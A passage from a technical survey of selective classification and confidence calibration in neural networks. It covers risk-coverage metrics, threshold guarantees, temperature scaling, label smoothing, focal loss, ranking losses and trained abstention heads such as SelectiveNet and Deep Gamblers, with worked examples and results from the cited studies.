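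This weighting can favour a system that is worse on both accuracy and AUROC. Suppose two systems each give ten answers, sorted from most to least confident. System A gets the first and last wrong, and system B gets the fourth, fifth and sixth wrong. A has higher accuracy (80% against 70%) and higher AUROC (0.50 against 0.43). But A has a worse AURC, averaged over the ten possible coverages (0.30 against 0.26, where lower is better). A has the better AUGRC (0.100 against 0.165), which is also better when lower.

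Traub and colleagues found such a case on CIFAR-10. A dropout-based score had a better AURC than one from a network trained with an abstention option, although the second system had better accuracy and better ranking. Four very confident mistakes, out of 446, caused the early peaks in the second system's curve. The images behind the most confident mistakes were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly measure errors in the test set. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets.

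AUGRC has a simple formula,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

and it equals half the chance that the more confident of two randomly drawn answers is wrong. It improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays fixed. But it gives equal weight to coverages that a particular user would never choose. A model with 90% accuracy and constant confidence has an AUGRC of 0.050, slightly better than the 0.051 of the perfect ranking in the table. A user who can tolerate at most 5% error could use the perfectly ranked model for 68% of questions and could not use the other at all. Similarly, someone who needs answers to only 30% of questions should prefer system B to system A. Traub and colleagues suggest computing a partial area when some range of risk or coverage is irrelevant. For a known application, the selective risk at the intended coverage is more informative than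 any of the four summaries.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Suppose an engineer wants an error rate below 20% and picks the lowest threshold that achieves it on labelled held-out data. The observed error rate may be low by luck, and trying many thresholds makes this more likely. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed a procedure that accounts for both problems. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, m held-out examples, a target error rate r\* and a tolerated probability of failure δ.

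The procedure sorts the examples by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. Suppose the classifier accepts n examples at this threshold and gets e of them wrong. The procedure then solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to e

for b. The left side is the probability of seeing at most e errors among n answers if the true error rate is b. The solution is an upper bound, because a true error rate above b would produce so few errors with a probability below δ. If b is below the target, the procedure lowers the threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise it raises the threshold. It repeats this as a binary search, which takes about log₂(m) steps.

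In the 100-answer example, the first model gets 12 of its 60 confident answers wrong, an observed error rate of 20%. For δ = 0.05 and a single threshold fixed in advance, b is about 0.30, so the data only support a guarantee that the error rate is at most about 30%. With 1,200 errors in 6,000 accepted answers, b would be about 0.21.

Strict targets need many examples. To guarantee an error rate below 1% with a probability of 99.9%, the engineer needs at least 688 accepted examples without a mistake. The search raises this number because the guarantee must cover all k steps. The procedure therefore replaces δ in the equation with δ/k, so that the failure probabilities of the steps add up to at most δ. With 5,000 held-out examples, the search has 13 steps and the minimum rises to 943 accepted examples without a mistake.

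Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with δ = 0.001 on three image datasets. For ImageNet they used about 25,000 images to set the threshold and a similar number to check it. These are some of the results for a ResNet-50 network, using the largest softmax probability as the score:

| Target error | Coverage on test images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
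| 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% |

The test error stayed below the guaranteed bound in every row reported for this network, but lowering the target error from 10% to 2% reduced coverage by more than half. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset where the network was 93.5% accurate before any abstention, the procedure met a 1% target while answering 78.6% of the images.

The guarantee assumes that the held-out examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same population, so it does not cover inputs from a different hospital or year. It also applies only to the average over all accepted inputs, and the error rate for a particular kind of input may be far above the target. Finally, the procedure cannot improve how the model ranks inputs by confidence. For the model with constant confidence, no threshold brings the error below 32%, and the search ends with a bound above the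 target.

The published proof also has a gap. It treats the threshold at each step as fixed, but from the second step of the search on, the threshold depends on the same examples used to compute the bound. Choosing the threshold on one held-out set and computing the bound on another avoids this problem.

### When ranking is enough

The procedure uses the confidence only to rank inputs, so any score that ranks them in the same order gives the same accepted inputs and the same bound. Chow's rule instead uses the confidence as a probability and compares it with a threshold of k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for a mistake divided by the reward for a right answer.

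Suppose someone distorts the first model's confidences, changing 0.95 to 0.70 and 0.55 to 0.60. The order stays the same, so a search on held-out data could find a threshold, such as 0.65, that selects the same 60 answers. With k = 3, these answers earn 12 points. But Chow's threshold is 0.75, so a system that applied it directly to the distorted confidences would abstain on everything and score 0.

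With its original confidences, the system makes the right decision when k = 3 but loses 60 points when k = 9. With the confidences corrected to 0.80 and 0.50, it makes the right decision in both cases, answering the 60 questions when k = 3 and abstaining when k = 9.

Both approaches need labelled data, either to tune the threshold or to fit the correction. A tuned threshold works for only one set of penalties or one target error rate, so a user with different penalties needs a new search. Calibrated confidence works for every user and gives them a probability they can combine with other information. But for a single application with a fixed target, calibration adds nothing to a good ranking.

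### Can rescaling change the ranking?

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant T, which engineers usually choose to minimise log loss on held-out data. With two classes, it can't change the order of any two inputs. Let d be the gap between the higher and the lower logit. Dividing numerator and denominator of the softmax by the larger exponential gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

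For any positive temperature T, confidence rises with the gap d, so changing T doesn't change the order of inputs by confidence. The system therefore accepts the same inputs at each coverage, and the risk-coverage curve stays the same.

With three classes, the confidence depends on two gaps:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d₁/T) + exp(−d₂/T))

Suppose the gaps are 1 and 10 for one photograph and 2 and 2 for another. The first has one close rival class and one that is almost ruled out, while the second has two rivals at a moderate distance.

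| Gaps from the top logit | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 0.731 | 0.537 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.787 | 0.452 |

The second photograph has the higher confidence at T = 1, but the first has the higher confidence at T = 4. Confidence depends mostly on the closest rival at low temperatures, and the number of rivals matters more as the temperature rises. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.45, where the two confidences are equal.

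Rabanser and Papernot give a similar example but expect such swaps to affect only a vanishingly small share of inputs, because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't show that swaps are rare, because moving from T = 1 to T = 4 swaps every pair whose confidences cross anywhere in between. The number of such pairs depends on the classifier and the data.

Other post-hoc methods can damage the ranking. Histogram binning gives all answers in a bin the same confidence, so the system can no longer rank them against each other. Rabanser and Papernot cite results from 2024 in which histogram binning and per-class rescaling methods consistently lowered AUROC.

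### The distance from a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot studied why real selective classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking. Their selective classification gap is the accuracy a perfect ranking would achieve at a given coverage minus the system's actual accuracy. If a model has accuracy a, a perfect ranking achieves accuracy 1 up to coverage a, and a/c at higher coverage c. At 60% coverage, the gap is 0.20 for the first model in the 100-answer example and 0.32 for the second. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals the E-AURC.

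They bound the gap by a sum of five terms:

- label noise among the accepted inputs, which no classifier could predict
- approximation error, from a classifier too limited to match the best possible one
- ranking error, which is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs
- statistical noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples
- a remainder for imperfect training, distribution shift and smaller effects such as tied scores

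The list is a useful guide to causes, but its terms can't be read as shares of the gap. As printed, the approximation term for two classes is zero whenever the classifier predicts class 1, even when the other class is more likely. Suppose every input has a 40% chance of belonging to class 1 and the classifier always predicts class 1. At 40% coverage the gap is 0.6, but the label noise is 0.4 and the approximation and ranking terms are zero, so the bound fails. Defining approximation error as the classifier's extra errors compared with the best possible classifier fixes the bound. But then label noise and approximation error add up to the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. The bound therefore holds without the ranking term and can't be used to measure how much of the gap bad ranking causes.

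The experiments give more direct evidence about ranking. Rabanser and Papernot trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared four sources of confidence. In self-adaptive training, the network's own predictions gradually modify the training labels. The ensemble averages five separately trained networks. For the smallest network, Rabanser and Papernot obtained these results:

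| Source of confidence | ECE | E-AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed nearly all of the measured calibration error but left the E-AURC almost unchanged. The ensemble was slightly less well calibrated than the rescaled network but had a much lower E-AURC. Ensembles are also usually more accurate than single networks, which by itself lowers the E-AURC, so better ranking may explain only part of the improvement.

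The same caution applies to their small test with language models. They gave multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark to two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and used the probability of the first answer token as the confidence. The larger model had an accuracy of 74.5% and an E-AURC of 0.082, compared with 59.6% and 0.107 for the smaller one. But for models with constant confidence, the same rise in accuracy would cut the E-AURC by 29%, more than the 23% observed. These figures are therefore no evidence that the larger model was better at ranking its answers. They report that on the smaller model, temperature scaling again reduced ECE without closing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both.

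### Conflicting results on calibration methods

Some studies found that calibration methods make abstention worse. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested training methods meant to reduce overconfidence. In one comparison, MobileNet-v2, a small image classifier, had an AUROC of 0.860 with ordinary training, and all five alternative methods lowered it. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards softened labels, gave 0.850, and focal loss, which puts less weight on examples the network already classifies well, gave 0.843. The smallest declines were within the baseline's reported variation, but focal loss also worsened the AURC, from 0.090 to 0.104.

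Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) evaluated 523 ImageNet classifiers and found, on the contrary, that temperature scaling can improve selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot describe the improvements as small but real.

Differences between the methods explain part of the conflict. Label smoothing and focal loss change the network's parameters, so they can change its answers and reorder its confidences in any way. Temperature scaling does not change the answers and can reorder confidences only through the differences between rival classes. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, leaves more room for this reordering than a two-class problem does.

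Some disagreement remains, because the same group's *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that many post-hoc methods also hinder the detection of errors. Along with the nearly unchanged E-AURC on CIFAR-100, this suggests that temperature scaling usually changes ranking only slightly and can improve or worsen it. That would make sense, since the temperature with the lowest log loss need not give the best ranking. An engineer who cares only about abstention can instead choose the temperature by AUROC or selective risk on held-out data, and keep T = 1 if no other temperature does better.

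### Unequal effects on groups

A threshold that lowers the overall error rate can raise it for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021). The following made-up figures show how it can happen:

| Group | Inputs | Accuracy on all inputs | Inputs answered | Accuracy on answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
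| A | 800 | 90% | 600 | 98% |
| B | 200 | 70% | 100 | 60% |
| Both | 1,000 | 86% | 700 | 92.6% |

Abstention raises overall accuracy by more than six points but widens the accuracy gap between the groups from 20 to 38 points. Group B also receives answers less often. This could happen if the classifier relies on a shortcut that works for group A but produces confident mistakes for group B. Right answers in group B then tend to have lower confidence than wrong ones, and the AUROC within the group is 0.38. The gap can widen even without this reversal. If confidence were uninformative in group B, its accuracy would stay near 70% while group A's rose to 98%.

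A guarantee for the whole population would not reveal the problem, because the overall error on answered inputs is 7.4%, which meets a 10% target, even though the error in group B is 40%. Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting the components of the gap separately for sensitive groups. An engineer can also compute the error bound for each group, but small groups may have too few examples for a useful bound.

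An operator can create such differences deliberately, for example by training a lending model to report low confidence for applicants the bank would prefer not to serve. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, showed that an operator can do this while keeping the model's accuracy high. His defence combines calibration audits with verifiable computation. If the model is right about 95% of these applicants but reports a confidence of 0.6, a reliability diagram for the group shows the gap, provided the audit data include enough of them.

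## Training classifiers to give calibrated probabilities

Guo and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-100: LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, and a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet. The ECE was typically between 0.04 and 0.10 across the 19 combinations of network and dataset they measured, which included classifiers of bird species, house numbers, news articles and film reviews.

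Guo and colleagues also varied one design choice at a time. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, as did networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, and networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. All of these choices had become common because they made networks more accurate or easier to train. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these choices caused the higher ECE, but they offered an explanation based on the training loss.

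### Why log loss inflates confidence

Classifiers normally train on log loss, which is −ln of the probability assigned to the true class. Each training step changes the parameters so as to move the logits against the gradient of the loss. For log loss, the gradient for the logit of class k is

p_k − y_k

where p_k is the softmax probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The gradient reaches zero only when the true class has a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce. So after a network has classified every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by making its logits larger.

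In the earlier example, a photograph had logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. If it shows a cat, doubling the logits lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14. But if a new photograph with the same logits shows a dog, doubling them raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. By the end of training, the classifier makes almost no such mistakes on the training set, so larger logits rarely raise the loss there.

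In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. After the 150th pass through the training data, its average log loss on test images rose. The rise came entirely from misclassified images, as the network grew increasingly confident in its wrong answers. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling.

Stopping training earlier is not a good remedy. In one of Guo and colleagues' runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss got worse. Mukhoti and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point by validation ECE improved calibration but significantly raised the test error.

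### Temperature scaling as the baseline

Temperature scaling can correct the inflated logits by dividing them all by a constant T. This works because engineers fit T on held-out data, where the network makes mistakes and large logits increase the loss on those mistakes. If training has doubled every logit, for instance, T = 2 undoes it exactly.

On CIFAR-100 this one number cut the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet from 0.165 to 0.013, and on ImageNet it cut a DenseNet's ECE from 0.063 to 0.020. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 of Guo and colleagues' 19 cases, and the exception was a news classifier whose ECE was already below 0.01. Histogram binning did better on another news dataset, where it reduced the ECE from 0.080 to 0.036, compared with 0.041 for temperature scaling.

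More flexible corrections generally did not do better. Matrix scaling replaces the single constant with a full linear transformation of the logits, which has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. When Guo and colleagues fitted it on 5,000 images, it raised the ResNet's ECE to 0.255. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier, but the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, which suggests that most of the overconfidence came from the overall scale of the logits.

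Temperature scaling takes a fraction of a second to fit and never changes the predicted class, so methods that require retraining need to offer some further benefit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls it the simplest and most effective post-hoc method. But a temperature above 1 lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, and Mukhoti and colleagues note that a temperature fitted on one population does not keep the network calibrated under distribution shift.

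### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the labels that the network trains on. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to improve accuracy, and Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, examined its effect on calibration. In place of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, the target for class k becomes

(1 − α) × y_k + α/K

where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class has a target of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The gradient is now p_k minus this target, so it reaches zero at a probability of 0.91. Above that, it pushes the confidence down.

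Label smoothing treats a confident wrong answer almost the same way as log loss does. Suppose the network gives a training photograph of a dog a probability of 0.90 for cat and 0.05 for dog, with the other eight classes sharing the rest. Log loss pushes the cat logit down with a strength of 0.90, and label smoothing with a strength of 0.89. Label smoothing mainly affects right answers, because making their logits ever larger no longer keeps reducing the loss.

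Müller and colleagues compared the result with temperature scaling:

| Task and network | ECE with ordinary training | After temperature scaling | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Label smoothing removed most of the miscalibration, but temperature scaling removed slightly more in every row of the table. The smoothing parameter α was not tuned extensively on ImageNet. In translation, the smoothed network was better calibrated and translated better than the ordinary one, but its log loss was worse.

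### A penalty on low entropy

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, left the labels alone and added a term to the loss:

loss = −ln p(true class) − β × H, with H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

H is the entropy of the output. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have the same probability, so subtracting it from the loss rewards outputs that spread probability more evenly. The new term adds β × p_k × (ln p_k + H) to the gradient for class k. For the dog photograph, with β = 0.1, this raises the downward push on the cat logit from 0.90 to 0.94.

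The penalty also limits confidence in right answers, by an amount that depends strongly on β. For ten classes, setting the gradient to zero gives an optimal confidence of about 0.9996 at β = 0.1 and about 0.48 at β = 1. Pereyra and colleagues chose β for accuracy. The best value was 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the test error fell from 1.28% to 1.17%. A network that fully minimized the MNIST loss would thus assign a confidence of about 0.48 to answers that are right almost 99% of the time. They did not measure calibration, and this example shows that better accuracy does not imply better calibration.

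### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true class:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

Here p is the probability of the true class and γ sets the strength. With γ = 0 it is ordinary log loss. Mukhoti and colleagues took it over from earlier work and proved that its gradient equals the log-loss gradient multiplied by

(1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ−1) × ln p

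For the dog photograph, p is 0.05 and the multiplier with γ = 3 is 1.26, so focal loss corrects this confident wrong answer more strongly than log loss does. For a photograph that the network classifies correctly with a confidence of 0.90, the multiplier is only 0.004, so the network learns almost nothing more from it.

The table compares the push on the logit of the predicted class under the four losses, for ten classes:

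| Loss | Wrong at 0.90 | Right at 0.90 | Right at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | down 0.90 | up 0.10 | up 0.01 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | down 0.89 | up 0.01 | down 0.08 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | down 0.94 | up 0.06 | up 0.003 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | down 1.14 | up 0.0004 | almost none |

All four losses push strongly against confident mistakes in the training set. They differ far more in how they treat correct answers, and continuing to raise the network's confidence in answers it already gets right makes it overconfident on new data.

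Mukhoti and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with log loss and with focal loss. Test loss on misclassified images rose much less with focal loss. Across several image and text datasets, they report that focal loss gave better calibration than log loss, label smoothing, the Brier score or the kernel penalty described below. Their best results came from combining focal loss with temperature scaling, so post-hoc correction was still useful.

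Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a set of photographs is so blurred that nobody can tell them apart, and 90% show dogs and 10% show cats. Log loss is lowest when the network gives dog a probability of 0.90. Focal loss with γ = 3 is lowest at about 0.65, and label smoothing with α = 0.1 at 0.86. Both methods train the network to give the more likely class less than its true probability, so they produce calibrated results only if this roughly cancels the overconfidence from overfitting. The best values of γ and α depend on the network and the data.

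### A calibration penalty

Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018), in *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings*, wanted to penalize miscalibration itself instead of confidence in general. ECE is unsuitable as a training loss because it jumps when a prediction moves from one bin to the next. They replaced the bins with a smooth measure, the maximum mean calibration error (MMCE), which compares every pair of predictions in a batch:

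MMCE² = (1/m²) × Σ (c_i − r_i)(c_j − r_j) × k(r_i, r_j), summed over all pairs i, j

In this formula, m is the number of predictions, r_i is the confidence of prediction i, and c_i is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The kernel k(r_i, r_j) = exp(−|r_i − r_j|/0.4) gives more weight to pairs of predictions with similar confidence. Training minimizes log loss plus a multiple of MMCE.

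For the 100 answers of the earlier example, the 60 confident ones have a total of 48 − 57 = −9 for c − r, and the other 40 have 20 − 22 = −2. The kernel between 0.95 and 0.55 is 0.37, so

MMCE² = (81 + 4 + 2 × 18 × 0.37) / 100² = 0.0098

which gives an MMCE of 0.099, close to the ECE of 0.11.

The gradient of MMCE for each prediction depends on the other predictions in the batch. If the network misclassifies one training image with confidence 0.99 and classifies many others correctly with confidence near 1, MMCE pushes down the confidence of the whole group, including the correct answers. Log loss would keep pushing the correct answers towards 1. But if the network classifies every training example correctly, no mistakes push the confidence down. MMCE, like log loss, is then lowest when every confidence is 1, so it can't prevent overfitting.

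Because models make mistakes less often on training data than on test data, Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain also tried giving the right and wrong answers in each batch equal total weight, which worked better. The reweighted version no longer measures calibration on the training set. For example, if all predictions have the same confidence, its value is lowest when that confidence is 0.5, regardless of the model's accuracy.

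Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain argue for MMCE mainly on the grounds that it does not lower justified confidence. On CIFAR-10, they report that the network trained with MMCE made 72% of its predictions at a confidence of 99.7%. The share was 40% at 99.6% with temperature scaling, and 7% at 96.9% with the entropy penalty. MMCE could therefore let someone who accepts only near-certain predictions automate many more cases. Kumar and his colleagues tested seven datasets and found that MMCE added at most 10% to training time.

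### The correctness ranking loss

The losses so far change the values of the confidences, and any effect on their order is a by-product. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, trained the order directly. During training, their method records how often the network has classified each example correctly so far. For two examples with success rates s₁ > s₂ and confidences r₁ and r₂, the added loss is

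max(0, (s₁ − s₂) − (r₁ − r₂))

The loss is zero once the confidences differ by at least as much as the success rates. Suppose the network has been right about one photograph in 90% of the passes and about another in 40%, but now gives them confidences of 0.95 and 0.90. The loss is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45, and its gradient raises the first confidence and lowers the second. If the network is confident in a wrong answer on an example it often gets wrong, that confidence therefore falls relative to its confidence on easier examples.

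Moon and colleagues report well-ranked confidences on standard image benchmarks, with almost the same amount of training computation as an ordinary classifier. The method also helped to detect inputs from outside the training distribution. But it has the same weakness as MMCE. If the network gets two examples right in nearly every pass, their success rates are almost equal and give little basis for ranking one above the other.

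### Why label smoothing makes abstention worse

Better calibration did not reliably lead to better abstention. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, label smoothing and focal loss lowered the AUROC of a small image classifier. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) tested label smoothing on larger tasks and worked out a reason for the harm. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label every pixel of street scenes. For each network, they varied only α.

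Label smoothing slightly lowered the error at high coverage. But as the coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon did worse than those trained on plain log loss, and a larger α made them worse still. When Xia and colleagues required an error rate of 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks had to abstain on almost every image.

The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10%, which came to 9,088 images. The ResNet-50 made these errors:

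| Training | Wrong photographs | Wrong sketches | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

The vision transformer showed the same pattern in a milder form, with errors rising from 125 to 548 between the first and last settings.

At first sight this is odd, because smoothing lowers every target by the same rule and so preserves their order. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would rank its answers as before. Real networks fit some inputs much better than others, and Xia and colleagues showed how this matters by subtracting the log-loss gradient from the label-smoothing gradient. For the largest logit, the difference is

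α × (1 − P_error) − α/K

where P_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. This is the extra downward push that smoothing adds, and it is stronger for predictions that are more likely to be right.

Suppose two ImageNet predictions have the same confidence, but one has a 10% chance of being wrong and the other a 60% chance. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the extra downward push is 0.090 for the first and 0.040 for the second. Over many steps, the prediction that is more likely to be right loses more confidence. The derivation concerns training gradients, but the expected effect also appeared on test images. Among predictions with the same softmax confidence, the smoothed ResNet-50 had larger top logits when it was wrong than when it was right. For the network trained on log loss, the top logits were roughly the same in both cases.

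This trace makes a repair possible. Logit normalization, which Cattelan and Silva had proposed in 2024, replaces the softmax confidence with the largest logit divided by the overall size of the logits:

score = max v_k / (Σ |v_k|^q)^(1/q)

The exponent q comes from a search on held-out data. Logits of (3, 1, 1) and (5, 3, 3) have the same softmax, but with q = 2 their scores are 0.90 and 0.76. So at equal softmax confidence, the prediction with the larger top logit now ranks lower, which is what a smoothed network needs. (Xia and colleagues subtract the average logit first, which would cancel a shift shared by every class. In real networks the effect must therefore come from the few large logits moving relative to the rest.)

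The repair brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones and had little effect on the ordinary ones. But the new score is not a probability, so a user who wants to apply Chow's rule has to calibrate it again.

Label smoothing became so standard in ImageNet training that papers often do not mention it. Large surveys, including the one of 523 classifiers by Galil and colleagues, had found that many strong classifiers were surprisingly bad at abstaining. Xia and colleagues checked the training recipes and found that many of the classifiers that abstained poorly had been trained with label smoothing, which they present as one potential cause. The recipes often contain other methods that alter the labels, such as mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and may also harm the ranking.

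Calibration and abstention can improve together if the penalty distinguishes between easy and hard examples. In *Learning Sample Difficulty from Pre-trained Models for Reliable Prediction*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023) multiplied the entropy penalty by a difficulty score for each training image. They computed the score with CLIP, a separate model trained on 400 million captioned images, so the classifier's overfitting did not affect the score. On ImageNet, their method raised a ResNet-34's accuracy by 0.55 points and lowered its ECE by 3.7 points. They also report better selective classification. The method probably helps because CLIP supplies information about the images that a uniform penalty lacks.

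### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Language models have recently given label smoothing a new use. Instruction tuning trains a base model on example requests and responses, and it tends to raise confidence more than accuracy. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three small open models with and without smoothing and tested them on multiple-choice questions, using one benchmark in 29 languages and another in 42. These are averages for the second, GlobalMMLU, with OpenHermes as the tuning data:

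| Model | ECE of the base model | After tuning | After tuning with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in every reported combination of model and tuning data, and accuracy barely fell. The improvement for Gemma was much larger than typical, though. On the other benchmark, MMLU-ProX, the ECE of Llama tuned on OpenHermes fell only from 0.159 to 0.153.

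A low ECE is also easier to achieve when the model knows little. The tuned Gemma answered 37% of the four-option GlobalMMLU questions correctly. If it had assigned a confidence of 0.25 to every answer, its ECE would have been 0.12, well below the 0.317 it had without smoothing. Huang and colleagues computed confidence over the listed answers and did not test abstention, so their results don't show whether smoothing damages the ranking in language models as it does in image classifiers. There is some theoretical reason for concern, because *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) shows that smoothing pushes the logits of all classes towards equality.

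Recent work has also revived the entropy penalty. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a temperature fitted on one subject area often fails on others, which is a greater problem for a general language model than for a classifier with one task. Their method fine-tunes the model on log loss while adjusting multipliers and offsets for the logits to raise the entropy of its outputs on held-out inputs. The log loss keeps the model from becoming uncertain about everything. They report good calibration on four preference-trained models, with the clearest gains on subjects outside the tuning data.

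## Training an abstention output into the network

Label smoothing, focal loss and similar methods change a classifier's confidence, but an engineer still has to compare that confidence with a threshold to decide when to abstain. Three methods from 2019 and 2020 gave the network an extra output for abstention and trained it together with the classifier. Each made fewer errors on CIFAR-10 than a plain softmax threshold at most coverage levels. Later experiments suggest that most of the gain came from better classifiers, and that softmax confidence is usually a better guide to which inputs to answer than the trained abstention output.

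### SelectiveNet

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) compares abstention to an exam in which students choose five of ten questions to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who has to study all ten. By the same reasoning, a network that will answer only 80% of its inputs might do better if its training largely ignored the other 20%.

SelectiveNet has a shared body and three output layers, called heads. The prediction head gives the usual class probabilities. The selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1, and a high value means that the network should answer. An auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training. The loss for the first two heads is

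Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ × max(0, c − ḡ)²

where ℓᵢ is the log loss on example i, c is the target coverage and ḡ is the average of g. The first term is the average loss, weighted by g. The second penalises the network for falling short of the target coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32.

Suppose four photographs have log losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1, and the target coverage is 75%. If g is 1 for all four, the weighted average loss is 0.6. Lowering g to 0 for the hard photograph cuts the average to 0.1 and ḡ to 0.75, which meets the target, so there is no penalty. Rejecting two of the easy photographs as well would leave the average at 0.1 but lower ḡ to 0.25, adding a penalty of 32 × 0.5² = 8. In general, minimizing the weighted average lowers g for examples whose loss is above the current average and raises it for those below.

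When g is close to zero for an example, the prediction head learns almost nothing from it. This is intended but risky early in training, when the network has not yet learned useful features and may reject the wrong examples. The auxiliary head reduces this risk by training on every example with ordinary log loss, so the shared body keeps learning from all of them. The total loss weights the auxiliary and selective losses equally.

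The penalty does not make the network meet its coverage target on new images. With a cut-off of 0.5 on g, a network trained for 70% coverage on CIFAR-10 answered 77.3% of the test images, and one trained for 95% answered 91.0%. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore choose the cut-off after training. For 70% coverage, they sort held-out images by g and set the cut-off to reject the lowest 30%. This needs no labels, because coverage depends only on how many images the network answers. By their formula, 5,000 held-out images give a 95% probability that coverage is within about 2 percentage points of the target. The formula does not apply to the error rate, which still requires the labelled procedure described earlier.

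SelectiveNet needs a separate network for each target coverage, but the benefit looks small. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained networks for five targets from 70% to 90% and adjusted each one to all five coverages. At 80% coverage, error rates ranged from 0.79% to 0.88%, and the network trained for 90% had the lowest. Training for a specific coverage mattered more when the network's target was further from the coverage being tested. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 70% had an error rate of 0.32%, compared with 0.51% for the one trained for 90%.

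A selection head also works for networks that predict a quantity and so have no softmax. On a concrete-strength dataset of only 1,030 examples, SelectiveNet had a mean squared error of 30.5 at 80% coverage, compared with 35.5 for Monte Carlo dropout, which ran the network 200 times per prediction.

### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, put the abstention output inside the softmax. A classifier for m classes gets m + 1 outputs that sum to one, and its loss is

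−ln(p_y + p_abstain / o)

where p_y is the output for the true class and o is a constant called the payoff. The formula comes from betting on horses. A gambler spreads her money over m horses and may keep some of it. If horse y wins, every unit she bet on it returns o units, so one unit of wealth becomes o × p_y + p_abstain. Minimising the loss is the same as maximising the average logarithm of this wealth, because the two differ only by the constant ln o.

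The payoff o is useful only between 1 and m. If o is below 1, every bet loses money, so the gambler should keep everything. If o is above m, she can always make a profit by betting equally on all the horses, so she should keep nothing.

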